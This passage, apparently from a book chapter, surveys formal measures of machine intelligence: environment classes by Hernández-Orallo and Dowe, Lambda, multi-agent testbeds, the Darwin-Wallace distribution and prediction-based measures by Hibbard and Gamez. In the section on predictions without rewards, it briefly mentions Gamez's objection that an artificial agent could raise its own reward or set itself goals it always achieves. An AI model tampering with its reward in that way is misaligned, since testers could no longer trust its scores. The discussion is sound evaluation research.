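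Local dynamics can make an environment much shorter to describe. A ring of 20 lamps, each either on or off, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements. If the dynamics are arbitrary, describing them takes a table that lists the next state of all 20 lamps for every arrangement, which is 20 × 1,048,576 = 20,971,520 bits. But if each lamp's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, a rule needs just eight bits, one for each combination of the three states.

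| Next state of a lamp depends on | Separate rule for each lamp | One rule for all lamps |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 lamps | 20,971,520 bits | 1,048,576 bits |
| Itself and its two neighbours | 160 bits | 8 bits |

Most of the saving comes from locality. Using the same rule everywhere reduces the total by a further factor of 20, and it means that what an agent learns in one place holds everywhere else.

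In the arbitrary environment, an agent sees one row of the table at each step. After 100 steps it has seen at most 0.01% of the rows, and it cannot infer the others from them. Under a shared local rule, every step shows 20 examples of the same eight-line table. From a random starting arrangement, the first step shows more than seven of the eight lines on average. An agent that can see only three lamps needs longer, but it can apply what it learns to the whole ring.

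Local dynamics also limit how much hidden parts matter in the short term. If an agent knows the rule and can see five lamps on either side of its own, it can calculate its own lamp's state five steps ahead. The unseen lamps can't affect that lamp before the sixth step, because their influence travels only one lamp per step.

An environment with local rules can still be complex. One of the 256 possible rules of this kind, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if the row is unlimited and starts in a suitable arrangement. Legg and Hutter's weights are already higher for shared local rules than for patternless tables, because a program for such a rule is far shorter. But some short programs are not local, such as one that switches off every lamp whenever the number of lit lamps is prime. A tester who wants locality therefore has to require it or choose an environment class that guarantees it.

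Hernández-Orallo and Dowe state reward-sensitivity and balance as formal conditions on environments, but they introduce locality only through how they construct particular classes of environments.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, and each action leads from one state to another or back to the same one. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's class, the agent has three actions and each state has a fixed reward between −1 and 1. They impose these constraints:

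- The agent can reach every state.
- From each state, it can reach the states that have a different reward.
- An endless random walk has an average reward of 0.

The lever game fits this class if we add a third action, waiting, and use three states: even, odd and just opened. A random agent spends a ninth of its steps in the just-opened state. If that state has a reward of 1 and the other two each have a reward of −1/8, the agent's average reward is 0.

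The second constraint does not guarantee that these environments are reward-sensitive, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say it makes them so. Suppose an automaton has two states, with rewards of 1 and −1, and every action leads from each state to the other. It meets all three constraints, yet the agent's choices do not affect its rewards. Requiring at least one state where two actions lead to different rewards would fix this.

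The class is also ergodic, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue against requiring test environments in general to be ergodic. It has no spatial structure, so locality does not apply, and its rules do not require a hidden state.

Finite automata also cannot express every computation. No finite automaton could control a door that opens whenever the agent has pulled two levers equally often, because the difference between the counts can grow without limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe regard finite automata as useful for testing learners before moving on to more powerful machines.

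### A grid with Good and Evil

Their next class of environments uses a 9-by-9 grid. At each step, the agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays still. The edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the left reappears on the right. Two objects, called Good and Evil, move around the grid, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. They can't share a cell, so if both are about to enter the same one, one is picked at random to move.

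The agent sees only whether Good, Evil or an edge of the grid is in each of the four adjacent cells. Its reward at each step is

r = 1/(d(Good) + 1) − 1/(d(Evil) + 1),

where d is the straight-line distance to each object, allowing for the wrapped edges.

Observation is therefore local, but the reward also depends on objects the agent can't see. If Good and Evil stand still and Good is three cells to the agent's left or right, the reward may be the same in either case. After one step to the left, the agent can tell from the reward which side Good is on, because the distance to Good becomes either two or four. The reward thus gives the agent some information about the hidden positions at every step.

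The grid also has hidden states like those in the lever game. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example, Good repeats the sequence up, up, left, right, down, down. In each round it visits the cell two above its starting point twice, going left after the first visit and down after the second. An agent that sees Good there has to remember which part of the sequence Good is in.

The environments are balanced because a random agent spends equal time in every cell in the long run, so its average reward from Good cancels its average penalty from Evil. They are reward-sensitive because the agent can always move towards Good or away from it. The agent can recover from every mistake, and its moves never affect where Good and Evil go.

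In one of the simplest environments, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent can wander until its reward exceeds 0.5, which happens only when it shares a cell with Good, and then move left forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe put the agent's average reward close to 1. This is too high, because the grid's edges wrap around, so Evil is never more than about 5.7 cells from the agent and no reward exceeds 0.85. If Good and Evil travel along different rows, the average is between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on how far apart the rows are.

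### The Lambda class

Hernández-Orallo introduced a much more general class of environments, called Lambda (Λ), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (2010). He wanted the environments to discriminate between agents, and a computer to be able to generate them and calculate their complexity.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, defines the space in full as a collection of cells, with arrows showing where each action leads from each cell. One action always leaves the agent where it is, at least one leads elsewhere, and there is a route from every cell to every other. If there are only two actions, the cells must therefore form a ring. With more actions, they can form a grid, a maze or an irregular network.

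The cells can contain any number of objects, and each object can follow any program, including one that reacts to the agent. Good and Evil run the same program, but Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative one. These rewards halve at every step, and the agent collects whatever is in the cell it enters. If Good leaves 1/2, an agent that goes there at once gets 1/2, and one that arrives a step later gets 1/4 unless Good is still there to renew the reward. Good and Evil can make several moves in one step, so following Good is not always an easy way to collect rewards.

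This design makes the environments reward-sensitive. If the agent stays put, it soon earns nothing, because Good and Evil leave no rewards in a cell that the agent occupies. If it goes to the cell where Good or Evil is now, it will collect some reward on the way or on arrival, because the traces shrink but never disappear. The difference can be very small, however, since a reward of 1/2 may have shrunk to 1/256 if the agent needs eight steps to get there.

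The environment is balanced because Good and Evil are symmetric. Only the agent under test can tell them apart; every other object receives the same symbol for both. Good and Evil start at random positions, so every course of events is as likely as the one with Good and Evil swapped and all rewards reversed in sign. A random agent's expected total reward is therefore 0.

An unlucky start can still distort a session. Insa Cabrera describes a ring where the agent can meet Evil but never Good because of the order in which they start. To prevent this, Good and Evil swap places at random intervals in the definition. With five cells and three actions, an interval can last up to 125 steps, so a short session may end before the first swap.

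In the version Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe, the agent sees only adjacent cells, while in Insa Cabrera's it sees the contents of every cell. Even then, the rewards lying in the cells and the objects' internal memory remain hidden. Insa Cabrera notes that different states can therefore look identical, even to an agent that sees the whole space and knows the objects' programs.

The dynamics are only partly local. Ordinary objects move along one arrow at a time, but an object that sees every cell can react immediately to something at the far end of the space. When Good and Evil swap places, they skip the cells between them.

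| | Automata | 9 by 9 grid | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward-sensitive | not guaranteed | yes | yes |
| Agent can always return to any state or cell | yes | yes | yes, but objects may have changed for good |
| Hidden states | not required | yes | yes |
| Local observation | no space | yes | depends on the version |
| Local movement | no space | yes | yes, for ordinary objects |
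| Can express any computation | no | no | yes |

Lambda can express any computation because Markov algorithms generate its spaces and objects. A Markov algorithm is a list of rules for replacing one piece of text with another, and such lists can compute anything a programming language can. A less expressive notation might make a space of 100 identical cells 100 times as complex as a single cell. In a universal language, a short program can produce a regular grid of 100 by 100 cells, so the grid counts as simpler than a much smaller irregular space.

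This power makes the class harder to use. Many random lists of rules produce text that does not describe a valid space, so the generator has to repair or discard the results. An object's complexity is also difficult to compute, because the tester has to check that the object's program finishes at every step. Researchers later tested people and programs with a prototype that used a simpler version of the class, in which objects no longer reacted to the agent.

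### Whether space favours some agents

In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain why Lambda has a space. Several agents can interact only if they share some rules about what each can perceive and do. Physics supplies these rules in the real world, and a space is a convenient way to supply them in a test.

But they object to using an ordinary two- or three-dimensional grid. People and many other animals have innate abilities for navigating such spaces, while blind people and some other species might be at a disadvantage. A programmer could also give an artificial agent, such as a robot, ready-made routines for distance and direction, which would raise its score without improving its general intelligence. They instead let the cells form any graph, with no fixed dimensions or directions.

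This reduces the bias, but it can also remove the regularity that makes a space worth learning. In the 9 by 9 grid, an agent that has tried "left" in a few cells can predict its effect in all the others. If the arrows between the same 81 cells were arbitrary, the agent would have to learn 4 × 81 = 324 connections and visit every cell to find them all. Such a space tests exploration and memory more than the ability to generalise.

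Weighting environments by simplicity favours regular spaces again, since rings and grids have short descriptions. Agents with a built-in sense of geometry may then regain some of their advantage. A tester could measure that advantage by giving an agent the same grid twice, once in its usual form and once as a plain list of cells with shuffled names. The connections would be identical, so the drop in score would show how much the agent relied on the familiar layout.

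### Broader lists of requirements

Other researchers began from the real world instead of from a formula. Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, identify eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that they consider important for human-level intelligence. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's summary, these amount to the following:

- The environment is complex and contains diverse objects that interact.
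- It changes by itself and reacts to the agent.
- It has regularities on several time scales.
- It contains other agents that affect performance.
- Its tasks are complex, diverse and novel.
- The agent may perceive only part of it.
- The agent has to respond quickly with limited computing resources.
- The agent exists continuously over a long period, so it has to balance immediate rewards against long-term goals.

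Laird and Wray use the list of characteristics to derive twelve requirements for designing an intelligent system, not to define a fair test. They present those requirements as a hypothesis about what is necessary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe still treat the characteristics as a good basis for choosing test environments, and note that neither IQ tests nor the Turing test has them all.

Some characteristics are hard to fit into a short test. Suppose the door in the lever game opened after an odd number of pulls for the first 500 steps, after an even number for the next 500, and so on. No agent could discover that the rule alternates in a session of 100 steps. A test that puts the agent in a new and unrelated environment every few minutes also provides little evidence of how it would manage a long, continuous existence.

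Thórisson and colleagues want an adjustable framework for building test environments rather than a fixed set. It should let testers combine, split and scale environments with predictable effects, automatically generate new ones to a specification, and analyse features such as complexity and similarity. They list eleven properties that the framework should support.

| Property | What the tester controls |
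|---|---|
| Determinism | how large a part chance plays |
| Ergodicity | how far the agent can undo its actions |
| Continuity | how finely space, time and other quantities are graded |
| Asynchronicity | whether events happen in fixed rounds or at any time |
| Dynamism | how fast and how much the environment changes by itself |
| Observability | the range, precision and refresh rate of the agent's sensors |
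| Controllability | the range, precision and delay of its actions |
| Parallel causal chains | how many processes run at once and affect each other |
| Number of agents | how many others are present |
| Periodicity | how much repeats, as day and night do |
| Repeatability | exact reruns, even of environments that involve chance |

Limiting the range of sensors and actions makes both local, although the list does not name locality. If ergodicity is treated as a setting, a tester can also avoid the dispute over second chances by running the same task with and without them and comparing the results.

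In their example, an agent starts at position (4, 10) on a plane and has to reach (3, 3). It can change each coordinate by at most 1 per step. It earns 10 when it reaches the target and loses 1 on every step that doesn't. The tester can change one line of the description so that the agent sees its own position one step late. An agent that relies on what it sees will step past the target's column, because the column still appears to be one step away. The agent's true position is now a hidden state, which it can work out by remembering its last move.

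Thórisson and colleagues criticise tests that generate environments from random programs, such as one by Legg and Joel Veness, because such programs rarely produce complex structure and their output is hard for people to analyse. A framework of simple, visible parts avoids this problem, but a person then has to decide which environments to build and how to weight them. Using program length was meant to remove this reliance on human taste.

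*FraMoTEC*, by Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, describes an early prototype of such a framework for physical tasks. The tester builds an environment from objects, motors, sensors and goals, and can hide an object by giving the agent no sensor for it. In one example, a car gets lighter as it burns fuel. Under the same force, a 1,200-kilogram car with 50 kilograms of fuel accelerates about 4% faster when the tank is nearly empty. An agent that cannot sense the fuel or the weight can still detect the change from the car's speed if the speed sensor is precise enough and the drive is long enough.

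## Environments with other agents in them

In most of the environments described so far, nothing learns from the agent or tries to beat it. Legg and Hutter's definition allows for opponents, because an environment can include a program that plays chess, but the weights make such environments extremely rare. Suppose the shortest program for an opponent that studies the agent's habits and adapts to them takes 1,000 bits. An environment built around this opponent has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹, so a tester who sampled by weight would never draw it. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) calls it virtually impossible to generate social behaviour at random from the formal definition. The Lambda class has the same problem, because almost all randomly drawn programs for its objects are too simple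 to produce social behaviour.

A short program could simulate a world in which social animals eventually evolve. But the agent would have to wait for them to appear, unless the program ran through their evolution before its first response. If that took 2¹⁰⁰ computation steps, the logarithm of the running time would add 100 to the environment's Ktmax.

Some researchers see neglecting other agents as a defect, because intelligence evolved among other living beings and human intelligence seems highly social. But someone who solves hard puzzles and handles people badly is arguably still intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave open whether social intelligence is separate from general intelligence, or whether general intelligence is the special case where other agents hardly matter. Either way, a measure that claims to cover a wide range of environments needs a better reason to ignore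 rivals and partners than that their programs are long.

A tester can put other agents into the environment, but then has to decide which ones. The rules of chess are the same against a beginner as against a grandmaster, so their length is a poor guide to how hard the game will be. The tester can't know the difficulty without knowing how intelligent the opponent is, and intelligence is what the test was supposed to measure.

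### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On More Realistic Environment Distributions for Defining, Evaluating and Developing Intelligence*, proposed to escape this circle by letting the other agents evolve. Their Darwin-Wallace distribution gives a probability to each combination of an environment μ and the m agents in it. In generation i, this probability is

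pᵢ(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) · pᵢ(π₁) · … · pᵢ(πₘ).

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Draw an environment with probability 2^(−K(μ)).
2. For generation 0, draw each agent in the same way, with probability 2^(−K(π)), so that very simple agents predominate.
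3. Let the agents interact in the environment for several steps and collect rewards.
4. With a fixed probability, replace the environment with a new one, drawn as in step 1. Each agent also dies with a probability that depends on its past rewards, and a new agent, drawn from the previous generation's distribution, takes its place.
5. Use the resulting distribution of agents for the next generation, and return to step 3.

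Environments are weighted by program length in every generation. Agents are weighted the same way in generation 0, but after that an agent's weight also depends on how well it and others of its kind have performed alongside other agents.

For example, suppose there are only two kinds of agent, a crude one with a 5-bit program and an adaptive one with a 15-bit program. The crude kind starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common, and under Legg and Hutter's weights this ratio would never change. Now suppose that half of the crude agents die in each generation, but only a tenth of the adaptive ones. At first, the adaptive kind becomes 1.4 times as common relative to the crude kind with every generation, and it is in the majority after 21 generations. A tester who draws opponents from generation 21 will therefore usually get an adaptive one. (In the full proposal the death rates would also change,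 because an agent's rewards depend on the agents around it.)

The distribution is uncomputable, and it leaves many choices open, including the number of agents, the length of a generation and the death rule. It needs a reference machine for the agents as well as one for the environments. Selection also favours whatever survives, which need not be intelligent. A crude agent that grabs the nearest reward can remain common for a long time if it does well among its own kind.

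Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggested a practical substitute, in which researchers build agents and use intelligence tests to select among them. Agents that reach a certain level on one test become the other agents in the next test, and the process repeats.

### What happened when researchers added other agents

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried out the effect of company with six agents in a simplified version of Lambda. Each space had nine cells, and Good and Evil repeated a random sequence of moves but avoided occupied cells. The six agents were:

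- an oracle, which knew where Good would go next and went there if it could;
- a follower, which moved to Good if Good was in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil;
- a random agent;
- three learning programs, Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which estimate from experience how good each action is in each situation.

When the agents competed, those in the same cell split its reward equally. When they cooperated, every agent received the average of all their rewards. The scores below are average rewards per step over 100 environments.

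| Agents present | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | alone | oracle highest, follower just above 0.5, random agent 0, learners approaching the follower after 10,000 steps |
| All six | competing | oracle and follower lower than when alone, random agent below 0, learners no better than the random agent |
| Three learners and the random agent | competing | learners below 0.02 after 10,000 steps |
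| Three learners | competing | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2 and QV-learning around 0.1 after 100,000 steps |
| Three learners and the random agent | cooperating | worse than when competing |
| Three learners | cooperating | slightly better than when competing, with SARSA gaining most |
| Two Q-learning agents against two SARSA agents | two teams | no significant difference between teams; in each, one agent around 0.13 and the other close to 0 |

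Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the learners' failure to the number of situations the learners had to tell apart. Good, Evil and a single agent can occupy nine cells in at most 9 × 8 × 9 = 648 ways. Every further agent multiplies this by nine, which gives 52,488 arrangements for three agents, 472,392 for four and about 38 million for six. The learners treated each arrangement as a separate situation, so in 10,000 steps with six agents they could meet only a tiny fraction of them. They did not fail because the oracle took all the rewards, since the follower still collected some, and the learners did hardly better after the researchers removed both the oracle and the follower.

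Cooperation made learning harder in another way, because agents have trouble working out which of their own actions helped. In a group of four, an agent that collects a reward of 1 raises the shared reward by only 0.25, and the other three agents' results can easily hide the change.

The experiments provide better evidence about the effect of the number of other agents than about the effect of their intelligence. The oracle and the follower, which do not learn, had fewer rewards to collect when their competitors were good. Even a random agent seriously hindered the learners. But when the researchers removed the random agent, they also allowed ten times as many steps, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from each change. A fairer test of the effect of intelligence would keep the number of agents fixed and replace weak ones with strong ones. The sharp drop in the learners'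 performance may also be limited to learners that store every arrangement separately, since a program that tracked only nearby agents would have far fewer situations to learn.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues infer that the Darwin-Wallace distribution might need few generations, because adding even unintelligent agents makes an environment much harder. This doesn't quite follow, since generation 0 already contains other agents. The experiments suggest that the presence of other agents makes an environment harder from the start, but not that selection quickly increases the difficulty.

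They also compared the learners' scores with the complexity of each environment, which they estimated by compressing a description of the space and of Good's and Evil's moves. Scores still tended to fall as complexity rose, and in the simplest environments Q-learning and SARSA did well even with other agents present. Difficulty therefore seems to come from both the environment and the agents in it.

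An environment that is balanced for one agent can become hostile when others join it, so that a random agent no longer averages 0. Suppose one cell has a reward of 1 and another has −1. A random agent alone averages 0. If a competitor always occupies the good cell, the random agent gets 1/2 when it goes there and −1 when it goes to the other, so it averages −1/4. A tester could restore the zero point by subtracting the random agent's score, but would have to measure that score again for each group of competitors.

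### Properties of a social testbed

Two agents can share an environment without interacting. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes. The tester can make each agent's reward depend on how the other does, by averaging their rewards or making them add up to zero. But neither agent notices the other, and the task is not social.

To rule out such cases, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo treat social intelligence as an average over environments, over the positions (or slots) an agent can take in them, and over line-ups of other agents:

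Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i, μ) Σ w(l) · R(π, μ, i, l).

R is the expected average reward of agent π in slot i of environment μ when the agents in line-up l fill the remaining slots, and each w is a weight. They then propose properties for judging whether a choice of environments and line-ups makes a good test. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) discusses the last five properties in the table separately.

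| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Action dependency | how much an agent's actions change when different agents fill the other slots |
| Reward dependency | how much its average reward changes when they do |
| Slot reward dependency | whether the rewards in two slots rise together (+1) or one rises as the other falls (−1) |
| Discrimination | how often two tested agents get different results |
| Grading | how often three tested agents can be put in a consistent order after meeting in pairs |
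| Competitive anticipation | how much better an agent does against a suitable opponent than against a random one |
| Cooperative anticipation | how much better two partners do together than each does with a random partner |
| Boundedness | rewards and total weights stay within fixed limits |
| Team symmetry | an agent's result does not depend on which slot or team it is in |
| Validity | the test covers all of social intelligence and nothing else |
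| Reliability | the test score is close to the value it estimates |
| Efficiency | reliability divided by testing time |

A simple chase game shows how two of these work. A predator and its prey start on opposite cells of a ring of four. Each round, both move one cell clockwise or anticlockwise at the same time. If they move in opposite directions, they land on the same cell, and the predator earns 1 and the prey −1. If they move in the same direction, the prey escapes and the rewards are reversed. The prey then starts the next round opposite the predator.

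Suppose there are three possible prey: one always runs clockwise, one changes direction every time, and one moves at random. A predator that expects the prey to repeat its last move averages 1 against the first prey in the long run, −1 against the second and 0 against the third. A predator that moves at random averages 0 against all of them.

In its simplest form, reward dependency is the proportion of pairs of line-ups for which the tested agent's average rewards differ. The tracker's average rewards differ for all three pairs of prey, so its value is 1, while the random predator's value is 0. If the two predators count equally, the game's reward dependency is 0.5.

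Competitive anticipation is half the difference between an agent's average against the opponent that suits it best and its average against a random one. It is (1 − 0)/2 = 1/2 for the tracker and 0 for the random predator. But a predator that always moves anticlockwise also gets 1/2 without anticipating anything, because it happens to catch the prey that always runs clockwise. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit that their definition is a simplification, and this case suggests using it together with action dependency. The anticlockwise predator has an action dependency of 0 because its moves are the same whatever the prey does, whereas the tracker adjusts to each prey.

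Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo analyse a larger chase on a 4-by-4 grid, in which three predators have six moves to catch one prey. The three pairs of prey and predator each have a slot reward dependency of −1 and the three pairs of predators each have +1, so competition and cooperation cancel out and the average is 0, even though the slots' rewards depend on each other. Team symmetry fails because the teams differ in size, so a tester has to try each agent in every role.

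The choice of other agents can also ruin this game as a test. If the three predators coordinate well, the prey has no chance, and the best possible prey gets the same score as one that stands still. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that although the game combines competition and cooperation, it can measure social intelligence only up to a limited level, because the results of sufficiently good agents no longer differ.

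### Scores that depend on the opponents

Changing the opponents can also reverse a ranking. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects decides every round whether to blame the other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo score this as 1/3 each if both stay silent and −1/3 each if both blame. If only one blames, that suspect gets 1 and the silent one gets −1.

The choice of opponents can change which agent ranks first. Suppose one agent, the blamer, always blames, and another, the copier, stays silent in the first round and then repeats its opponent's last move. Against opponents that always stay silent, the blamer averages 1 and the copier 1/3. Against copiers, the blamer averages −1/3 in the long run and the copier still gets 1/3. If all opponents are of these two kinds, the blamer ranks first when more than half of them always stay silent, and the copier ranks first when fewer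 than half do. Neither ranking is more correct until someone decides which opponents to count.

Hernández-Orallo considers this dependence the main problem with evaluating agents by matches. Results from competitions with different participants are not directly comparable, and an agent can win one year's competition without being better than the previous year's winner.

One option is to rate agents by their results against each other, as the Elo system does in chess. Elo predicts a player's expected score from the difference between the two players' ratings, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to about 91%. The formula has the same shape as the curve in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. Ratings can link competitions that share some players, but they do not provide an absolute scale, because adding 100 points to everyone's rating would leave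 all the predictions unchanged. Ratings also fail if A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three players get the same rating, and Elo wrongly predicts that every game will be even.

Hernández-Orallo suggests keeping all former participants in later competitions, which would provide the necessary links, but new agents could then specialise in beating old and weak ones. A standard set of opponents has a similar problem if its members are known in advance. In draughts, for instance, designers could build a player specifically to face Chinook, a program that plays the game perfectly.

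Testers could instead generate fresh opponents from a programming language for agents. Random generation rarely produces good players, so Hernández-Orallo proposes giving the generated opponents an advantage, such as better sensors or extra information about the match. Testers could also select the opponents that perform best. In an experiment he reports, researchers tried 2,000 generated policies against 50 different teams of competitors, in 100,000 sessions of 300 steps each. When they used the eight best policies as competitors, average rewards fell but the results covered a wider range. This experiment supports the idea behind the Darwin-Wallace distribution better than the 2012 experiments do, because its stronger competitors were selected by performance.

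The variety of the other agents matters as well as their strength. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend a mixture of random agents, agents with fixed rules, learners and humans, with both low and high social intelligence. The set of all possible agents would be the most general choice, but it is far too large to test against, and it is unclear how to weight its members. A smaller, well-defined set is practical, but scores from it measure social intelligence only relative to that set.

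Universal intelligence already depends on the choice of reference machine, so this loss of an absolute scale is only a limited change. A tester can publish the reference machine, the program that generates opponents, its settings and the weight given to each line-up. Two laboratories could then compare results even if they drew different opponents. Human opponents are harder to standardise because they learn from one match to the next and nobody can rerun them.

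## Measuring intelligence by prediction

The tests described so far score agents by the rewards they collect. Some researchers would rather score how well an agent predicts. They regard prediction as closer to intelligence than success is, because knowing what each action would lead to helps an agent choose, whatever its goal. Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), calls prediction "the essence of intelligence". Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), proposes that anyone who could accurately measure a system's ability to predict could accurately measure its intelligence.

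When an environment is used to test prediction, the agent's actions don't have to affect rewards, but the environment must have a pattern to discover and an answer that the evidence supports. The tester also needs a way to find out what the agent expects.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. It considers every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). The probability of each possible next symbol is the share of the total weight held by programs that output it next. Suppose only two programs fit the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1: a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 16-bit program that continues with 1. The first has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight of the second, so the predictor expects 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%.

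If the predictor always guesses the more probable of the two digits, it makes at most K errors on a sequence whose shortest program has K bits, even if the sequence never ends. Each error eliminates at least half the total weight of the programs that still fit the sequence. This total starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the shortest program, so it can halve at most K times.

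No computer can run this method, for the same reason that none can compute K. It also gives probabilities, whereas an examiner usually wants one right answer.

### Letter series with one right answer

Hernández-Orallo's C-test applies the same preference for short programs to items that people can solve. A series can easily have two reasonable continuations. For example, a, b, d, … could continue with g, if the gaps between letters grow by one each time, or with h, if each letter's position in the alphabet is double the last. Both answers are equally well reasoned, so the C-test excludes any series that a rival pattern of similar complexity also fits. The series a, d, g, j, … is acceptable because any pattern that leads to a letter other than m is much more complicated.

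When Hernández-Orallo gave the C-test to people in the late 1990s, their scores correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test. This suggests that items chosen using theory can measure much the same thing in people as items chosen by psychologists.

People who are good at continuing series tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning too, which is why such items are informative about people. This correlation does not hold for machines, because a program can have the one skill without the others. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program for common types of IQ question. It scored close to the human average on several published tests, although it could do nothing else.

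### Predicting an opponent

Hibbard's measure makes it harder for a specialist of this kind to score well, because the series reacts to the agent. He also wanted to correct two features of earlier measures. Universal intelligence counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn. And a test with a finite number of environments, like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's, cannot distinguish between agents above some level of ability.

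In each round of Hibbard's game, a predictor (the agent) and an evader (the environment) choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. Each then sees the other's choice. The predictor has learned an evader if it wins every round from some point on. Hibbard arranges the evaders in levels of increasing power, and an agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

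One version of the measure limits how many internal states an evader may have. At level 1, an evader has a single state and can only follow a fixed rule based on the predictor's last digit, so there are four possible evaders. To beat a level, Hibbard's method lists all its evaders, crosses out any that don't fit the rounds so far, and follows the first one left. Here is how the method does at level 1, assuming the list follows the table's order and both sides treat the digit before the first round as 0.

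| Evader's rule | Evader's first five digits | Predictor's first five guesses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | none |
| Always 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 | round 1 |
| Repeat the predictor's last digit | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | none |
| Reverse the predictor's last digit | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 | rounds 1 and 3 |

This predictor makes no errors after round 3. Hibbard records this result as (1, 3), where the second number measures how quickly the agent learned. The predictor fails at level 2 because an evader with two states can alternate between 1 and 0, which empties the list. The same method works at any level, and an evader that runs this method and reverses the resulting guesses escapes every predictor of that size. There is therefore no highest level, although every finite machine has a finite level.

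The levels soon become too large to test in full. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible rule tables for evaders with two states, 6⁶ = 46,656 for three, and 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, for ten. An agent also fails a level if there is even one evader in it that the agent cannot learn. Hibbard suggests that the test could instead require the agent to be right in some proportion of rounds between half and all.

That change would matter against stronger opponents. An evader that can simulate a deterministic predictor can make even a clever one lose every round, while an agent that tosses a coin wins about half. Under the original rule, neither agent counts as having learned to predict the evader.

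### Computing time and growth rates

In Hibbard's other version, the evaders are programs, and each level limits how long they may compute before they respond. In his suggested ordering, an evader at level 50 must, after some point, respond in fewer than 50 computation steps. At level 150 it has up to 50n steps in round n, and higher levels allow much faster growth. A predictor with enough time can beat any level by running every short program up to the limit and copying the first that matches the evader's past responses. An agent's level therefore depends heavily on its computing power. Hibbard accepts this because he sees value in measuring whether an agent can succeed, regardless of the resources it uses.

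This version rates a predictor by how fast an evader's computing time can grow while the predictor can still learn it, and it numbers these growth rates with one particular list. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate these two ideas and consider the list somewhat arbitrary. In Hibbard's ordering, going from level 49 to level 50 gives an evader one more computation step per round, whereas going from level 100 to level 101 lets its computing time grow without limit.

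They therefore try other ways to classify growth. Computer scientists write O(n²) for anything that grows no faster than a constant times n². A predictor could be rated O(n²) if it learns every evader whose computing time is O(n²). These ratings make fine distinctions, but they are labels, and a predictor can have many at once.

Alexander and Hibbard prove that real numbers cannot measure how fast functions grow if faster growth must always mean a higher number and the numbers have no upper limit. Under these conditions, there are functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … with numbers above 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function whose value at n is f₀(n) + … + fₙ(n) eventually overtakes each of them, so its number would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does. Ordinals are one alternative, because they continue past the whole numbers. In one such scheme, the function n has the first infinite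 ordinal, ω, while n + 1 has ω + 1 and n² has ω².

None of these variants is computable. Alexander and Hibbard's proof for the original measure uses a predictor that guesses 1 until some unrelated program finishes, then plays very well. To tell whether this predictor ranks above one that guesses 1 forever, a tester would have to know whether the program ever finishes, which no general method can determine.

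To apply the measure to a general AI system, they propose telling it to play the game and rating its predictions. They concede that such a system could do poorly at this game and still excel at other things, just as it could play chess poorly and excel elsewhere.

### Predictions without rewards

Matching an evader's digits still amounts to earning a reward, and Gamez wants to remove rewards from the measure altogether. In one of his examples, two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and work out the same plan, but only one is strong enough to carry out the plan. Under a measure based on rewards, the stronger agent would count as more intelligent. Gamez also objects that an artificial agent could set itself goals it will achieve whatever happens, or raise its own reward.

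His last two objections do not apply to the tests in the earlier sections, where the tester decides what earns a reward and keeps it out of the agent's control. The rock example raises a valid concern, but a tester can avoid the problem by making every action as easy as pressing a button.

A prediction test has to specify what the agent should predict. Gamez imagines a person, a dog and a small robot with ultrasonic distance sensors in the same room. It would be unfair to test the person on smells that only the dog can detect, or the dog on colours it cannot see. He therefore compares each agent's predictions with its own later internal states, such as its sensor readings.

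Both the prediction P and the actual outcome Q are probability distributions. Gamez measures the gap between them by the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

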